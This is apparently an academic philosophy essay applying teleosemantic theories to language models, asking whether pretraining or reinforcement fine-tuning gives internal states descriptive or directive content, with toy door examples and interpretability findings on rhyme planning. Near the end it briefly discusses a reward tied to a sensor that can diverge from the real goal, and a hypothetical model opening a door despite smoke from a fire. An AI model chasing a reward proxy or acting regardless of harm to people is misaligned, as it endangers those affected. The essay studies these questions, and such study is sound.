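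Developers copy a model because it works, so the copy has its weights because of what the same weights did in the original. The copy therefore fits Millikan's definition of function better than the original, whose weights weren't copies of anything. Developers also make many copies of successful models and abandon others, which is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is. But this selects whole models, so it does little to establish the function of any one activation.

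A copy of a trained network keeps its contents when engineers put it into a new system. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks down a request into steps for a robot to carry out. They conclude that the model represents no more than it did before it was connected to the robot, because the robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights. If the engineers trained the model on the robot's results, its states could acquire new functions.

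### Internal states and output sentences

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a language model's sentences have meaning when internal states with content help to cause them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that a model's sentences are meaningless because it has at most the intention to predict a token. The paper compares the model with a woman called Sita, who tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She has beliefs about the routes and wants to answer sincerely, so she intends to communicate what she believes.

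In Millikan's theory of language, a sentence can have a meaning that doesn't come from the state that produced it. On her view, which Shea doubts, words and sentence forms have functions of their own. A language model reproduces these forms from human text, so its sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" can have its ordinary meaning even if no activation in the model represents Poland.

If Millikan is right, a sentence and the activation that produced it can differ in whether they are correct. If Poland secretly moved its capital to Kraków, the sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" would be false. But if pretraining gave the activation the function of matching what people write, the activation would still have performed that function.

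## Do next-token pretraining and reinforcement fine-tuning give different directions of fit?

The activation that leads a model to answer "Warsaw" may have the function of matching what people write, but it also makes the model produce a word. To tell whether it describes or directs, it seems natural to look at how developers trained the model. During pretraining, the model can only match text that is already fixed, whereas during reinforcement fine-tuning it produces its own text and gets a score for it. This suggests the simple view that pretraining gives a network's states descriptive content and reinforcement gives them directive content. Neither Millikan nor Papineau has proposed this view, but it is a natural first guess from their theories. It assumes that training can give such states content at all.

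### The two objectives

Suppose a training text consists of the tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*_T. Pretraining reduces the cross-entropy loss,

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model assigns to the token at position *t*, given all the tokens before it. ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ sums over positions 1 to *T*. So *L* is the average of the losses for single tokens, such as "way" in the sentence from *Anna Karenina*. At each position, the model receives the real preceding text, even if it predicted something else.

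In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model receives a prompt *q* and produces an answer *y*, and a scoring procedure gives the answer a reward *R*(*y*). The aim is to raise the average reward,

*J* = Σ *p*(*y* | *q*) *R*(*y*),

where *p*(*y* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to the prompt, and Σ now adds up over all possible answers. Changing a weight *w* changes the probabilities but not the reward for any particular answer. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of *J* is the average, over the model's own answers, of *R*(*y*) times the slope of ln *p*(*y* | *q*). The basic policy-gradient method therefore lets the model produce an answer and then changes each weight by the rule

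new *w* = *w* + *η* × *R*(*y*) × (slope of ln *p*(*y* | *q*) with respect to *w*),

where *η* limits the size of the step, as before. Since ln *p*(*y* | *q*) is the sum of the logarithms for the answer's separate tokens, a reward for the whole answer affects the early tokens as well as the last one. Developers use refinements of this rule, such as subtracting the average reward so that poor answers become less likely.

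Like reinforcement, pretraining changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the logarithm of a token's probability. But pretraining uses tokens from an existing text, while reinforcement uses tokens that the model produced and multiplies the change by the reward. Neither rule has a term for what the model brings about in the world, so whether reinforcement favours bringing something about must depend on what earns the reward.

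### Three ways to train a network about a door

In an invented example, a door is open 80% of the time when left alone, and a network has one weight *w* and no input. The network outputs "open" with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and otherwise outputs "closed". The slope of ln *p* with respect to *w* is 1 − *p*, and the slope of ln(1 − *p*) is −*p*.

1. **Records.** We train the network by cross-entropy on records of the door. On average, each step changes the weight by *η* × [0.8(1 − *p*) − 0.2*p*], which simplifies to *η*(0.8 − *p*). The weight therefore stops moving, apart from small fluctuations, when *p* is 0.8.
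2. **Opening.** We connect the network to a motor that opens the door when the output is "open" and shuts it when the output is "closed". The reward is 1 if the door is then open and 0 if it isn't. The average change is *η* × *p*(1 − *p*), which is always positive, so *p* goes to 1.
3. **Guessing.** We disconnect the motor and give a reward of 1 if the word is right about the door. "Open" is right 80% of the time and "closed" 20%, so the average change is *η* × 0.6*p*(1 − *p*), and *p* again goes to 1.

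The simple view is right about records and opening but wrong about guessing. On Shea's definitions of descriptive and directive content, "open" is directive in the opening case because earlier outputs of "open" earned the reward by getting the door open. In the guessing case, they earned it because the door was open regardless of the output, so "open" describes the door. Nothing in that network is directed at opening it, even though we trained the network by reinforcement. If the door is locked, the guess is false, whereas the output that was supposed to open it is unsatisfied.

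The rules for opening and guessing differ only by a factor of 0.6. With a suitable step size, the two networks would change in the same way on average and could end up with the same weight, so we couldn't tell them apart by looking inside. Their direction of fit depends on whether the word's effect on the door explains the reward, which is a fact about the network's history.

The difference between 0.8 and 1 comes from how we score the network and does not correspond to the difference between describing and directing. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives an accurate probability, while the expected reward for being right is highest when it always chooses the likelier word. Always guessing "open" earns 0.8 on average, but guessing it 80% of the time earns 0.68.

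A network that always outputs the same word seems to represent nothing, but it is easy to add what is missing. We could ring a bell or sound a buzzer to request that the door be open or shut, and reward the opening network when the door ends up as requested. We could also let the guessing network detect whether light is coming through the doorway. Each network would then have two outputs that varied by a rule, and the two networks' outputs would differ in direction of fit for the same reason as before. Ward would probably still call the opening network's output a trigger, since the motor has only one way of opening the door.

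Training on records can also favour an effect on the door if we select among whole networks. Suppose a porter reads the network's word and sets the door to match, and we then train the network on a record of where the door ended up. The record is "open" with probability *p*, so the average change is *η*(*p* − *p*) = 0, and gradient descent does not reward the network for influencing the door. But suppose we make a thousand such networks with different starting weights and keep the one with the lowest loss. That network will nearly always output the same word, because doing so makes its door easy to predict. We have then selected a network for its effect on a door, even though each network was trained only to predict.

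The guessing case resembles Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of judges who reward truthful answers. In both, reinforcement gives a state the function of matching how things are.

### Predicting a word and producing it

The records case seems to involve no directing, but a language model has many layers, and an activation in one layer may direct the layers after it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They built an approximate copy of it out of 30 million features, units that often correspond to a single recognisable concept. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to test hypotheses drawn from the copy.

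When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". Before it did, features for Texas were active, as were features that the researchers labelled "say Austin" because they made that word more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model output "Sacramento".

The label "say Austin" sounds like an instruction, and the feature's immediate job is to get the later layers to give "Austin" a higher probability. But during pretraining this reduced the loss only if "Austin" was the next word of the text, which the model could not influence. If we apply Millikan's definitions to the later layers, the feature both directs them to raise the probability of "Austin" and describes the next word as "Austin". If it can raise the probability in just one way, it may be only a trigger rather than a directive. Even if it is a directive,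 it directs only the model's own output.

Other features aren't tied to one output. When Haiku completes a line of code that multiplies 4 + 5 by 3, its "4 + 5" features push it towards outputting "9", but they also supply an intermediate result for the multiplication, and the model correctly outputs "27". Another feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It is active in ordinary sums, in tables of astronomical measurements, and in a citation where the model works out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Replacing this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the model's output for the year from 1995 to 1998. Features with such varied uses are better candidates for pure description than "say Austin" is, for the same reason that Anna's belief about the fridge is.

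### Does a planned rhyme describe or direct?

To write a rhyming couplet, a model has to choose words that lead up to a suitable ending. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model rephrased the line so that it ended in "habit". Suppressing the features for both words and adding one for "green" changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed some, or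 the model may not always plan.

The "rabbit" state looks like Millikan's example of intending to see the dentist. It helps to make the line end in "rabbit", and the model relies on that ending when it selects "like". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call these two roles forward and backward planning. They add that the features involved seem to just represent the word, whether or not the model is planning. These features resemble Shea's place cells, which describe or direct depending on how the brain is using them.

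These experiments show what the state does. To find out whether that is its function, we also have to consider the training, and here we are applying teleosemantics to results that the researchers obtained for other purposes. When a model trains on a poem by a human author, the whole line already exists. A "rabbit" state at the line break helps the model predict "like" and "rabbit" because the author was working towards "rabbit", but it has no effect on how the author's line ends. So as far as pretraining goes, the state describes how the line will end. When the model later writes its own poem, the same state does bring about the ending, but pretraining didn't select it for doing so.

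Suppose developers then reward the model for complete couplets that rhyme. The policy-gradient rule makes every word of a successful couplet more likely, including the early ones, and so strengthens whatever led the model to the rhyme. The "rabbit" state now persists partly because it gets lines to end in rhymes, which gives it a directive function. The model might behave as it did before, except that it rhymes a little more reliably. Shea finds the same kind of change in the rat that learns to turn on a light.

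If this is right, models that have only been pretrained should contain states that look like plans. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models, most of them in both a pretrained version and one tuned to follow instructions. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for lines with one rhyme and for lines with another, then added this difference at a single token of the first line. This changed the rhyme at the end of the second line in all the models, though less reliably in the pretrained versions that were worst at rhyming. They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to supply that word again. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in that line had prepared for the rhyme.

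The pretrained versions show that such states can arise without reinforcement. The effects were generally stronger in the instruction-tuned versions, as we would expect if further training gave the states a directive function. But instruction tuning often includes imitating example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why reward might matter. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" is coming. Suppressing the "accountant" features made the right article less likely, and amplifying them helped models that had got it wrong. In couplets, the larger models could often be steered to a new rhyme, but the words they wrote before it didn't make that rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen point out that failing to prepare does a model little harm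 during pretraining, because the text supplies "an" even if the model predicted "a". A model that trains on its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the account based on function, since only a model trained on its own outputs comes to write "an" because of what writing it leads to.

Other models may not plan at the line break as Haiku does. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a probe could detect the coming rhyme there in the largest models of three families, including one with 70 billion parameters. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of cases. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line. These models carry information about the rhyme at the line break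 but don't seem to use it, so we have no good reason to say that this information either describes or directs.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models that are very small by current standards, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one test, Jacopin added a feature at the line break that promotes a certain word, then let the model write the whole line. The word came first in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme stayed the same. In these models, the feature seems to work like "say this now" rather than "end the line with this". Jacopin takes the result to limit where the finding about Haiku applies, not to refute it. The test used features that promote a word directly, so it could have missed a plan in some other form. But replacing the entire activation at the line break also had almost no effect on the rhyme.

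### What reinforcement does with descriptions

Reinforcement can also put a descriptive state to a new use without making it directive. Suppose the network that detects light through the doorway has a state that describes the door as shut, and we then reward the network for opening the door whenever it is shut. Training will connect this state to the output "open", which is directive. The state still helps only because the door is shut when the state occurs, so it still describes the door as shut. Similarly, the state that represents the light in Dretske's rat doesn't become a command to press the lever.

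Some reinforcement systems even acquire descriptions from the rewards themselves. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Q-learning, a method that estimates how much total reward will follow from taking an action *a* in a situation *s*. This estimate is called *Q*(*s*, *a*). After each action, the system moves the estimate in the direction of the error,

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

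where *R* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the action that now looks best, and *γ* is a number that usually makes later rewards count for less. If *R* is 0, *γ* is 0.9, the best action in the new situation has an estimate of 10 and the old estimate is 5, the error is 4 and the old estimate goes up. An action that earns nothing at once can thereby get credit for making a later reward possible.

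In the door example, nothing follows the reward, so the error is *R* − *Q*. If we use Q-learning for the guessing case, the estimates for "open" and "closed" approach 0.8 and 0.2. A system that always chooses the output with the higher estimate will always output "open", but its estimate for "open" still matches how often the door is open. The policy-gradient network has no such number, because its weight keeps growing. So two reinforcement methods can produce the same behaviour from the same rewards but differ in what their internal states could describe.

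Q-learning's estimates raise the same difficulty as pleasure. They also determine what the system does, so we could call them strengths of commands. But the case for calling them descriptions is better than it was for pleasure, because the learning rule corrects each estimate by comparing it with the reward that follows.

### A reward is not yet a goal

A system trained by reinforcement need not have reward as its goal. In the opening case, the scoring program is outside the network, and nothing inside the network represents the reward. If we switched off the scoring program after training, the network would go on outputting "open".

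Reward isn't a good candidate for the content of the network's outputs either. Every successful output earned a reward, whatever it did to the door. Millikan's mapping rule therefore excludes reward, just as it excludes colony growth from the directive content of a bee dance.

The rule still allows some contents we might want to exclude. Suppose the reward depends on a sensor that reports whether the door is open. The sensor was always right during training, so "open" could direct the motor to open the door or to get the sensor to register an open door. These outcomes can differ if someone later tapes over the sensor. Shea's preference for unmediated explanations supports the sensor reading, because the sensor's report directly determined the reward. The developers' purpose supports the door reading, since they chose the sensor only as a way of checking the door. We have to decide whose selection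 counts before teleosemantics can settle the matter, and the same problem arises when human judges decide the reward.

Testing the finished network may not settle the question. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) find technical and conceptual problems both with tests that look for goals in a system's behaviour and with tests that look for them in its internal states. Behaviour alone can't show whether the network responds to the door or the sensor while the two agree. If taping over the sensor changed the network's behaviour, this would show what the network responds to now, but not what its outputs were selected for.

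### Is a system trained by reinforcement an agent?

Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement can be agents and that systems trained to match given answers are not. He contrasts AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs from correctly labelled examples, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the score. AlexNet's label for one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next, whereas DQN's moves change the game, and its learning method favours moves that lead to higher scores later. On Butlin's account, an agent must have learned to produce outputs because of what they contribute to success over a series of interactions.

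A state can have directive content in a system that isn't an agent. By Butlin's standard, our opening network isn't an agent, because its output never affects its next input. Butlin says the same of systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best. But if the network opens or shuts the door on request, its outputs direct the motor as clearly as any simple signal does.

Butlin applies his account to language models that have only been pretrained and concludes that they aren't agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. He adds that learning to look ahead at words that might follow wouldn't make such a model an agent if it did so only to predict the next word. This fits the conclusion that pretraining alone makes the model's representation of a planned rhyme only descriptive. Reinforcement fine-tuning seems to supply what is missing, since each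 token the model produces becomes part of its next input and the reward depends on the whole answer. But Butlin doesn't argue for this extension of his account.

Butlin also discusses a system that learns by imitation to behave exactly as an agent would. He denies that it is an agent, because its training wasn't sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. A pretrained model that writes "Close the door" is likewise imitating people who used such sentences to get doors closed. Even if the sentence keeps that function, as Millikan's theory of language allows, it doesn't follow that any activation in the model directs anyone to close the door.

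Butlin's use of "goal" is also weaker than the ordinary one. A system has a goal in his sense if its history makes it subject to a certain standard of success. He explicitly isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual. He counts both Monte Carlo control and R-Max as agents. Monte Carlo control learns by averaging the rewards that have followed each action and never represents the situations its actions lead to. R-Max records which situation follows each action and works out several steps ahead which sequence of actions will earn the most reward. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

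### What would still be missing?

A network might have many directive states without acting as a unified agent. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea argues that theories of agency based on internal representations have neglected this. Identifying a system's goals from its overall pattern of behaviour can only yield goals that fit together reasonably well, but if each internal state has its own content, nothing guarantees that the states will work together. Shea's example is someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends. Someone who gave up food for respect at one moment and respect for food at the next might end up with neither. Shea concludes that the ability to weigh goals against each other in a fairly stable way helps make a system more of an agent. He thinks this matters more as a system gets better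 at pursuing each goal, because it then has more ways to undermine itself.

This applies to language models, since developers reward them for many things. Suppose one set of rewards favours short answers and another favours complete ones. Each set might establish states that direct the model towards that result, without giving the model a consistent way to choose between the two results. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that whether language models have beliefs and desires depends largely on whether their outputs are stable enough for us to explain them as promoting goals. They found the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive.

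Even a coherent set of directive states might not amount to wanting anything. Rats can keep pressing a lever out of habit after they have stopped wanting the food, and a trained network could do something similar. Suppose developers have rewarded a language model for getting doors open, and it now reads that opening a particular door would let in smoke from a fire. If the model outputs "open" anyway, that output still directs the motor to open the door, because of how earlier outputs earned their rewards. But if the model wanted the door open only so that people could get through safely, the news about the fire should have changed what it did.
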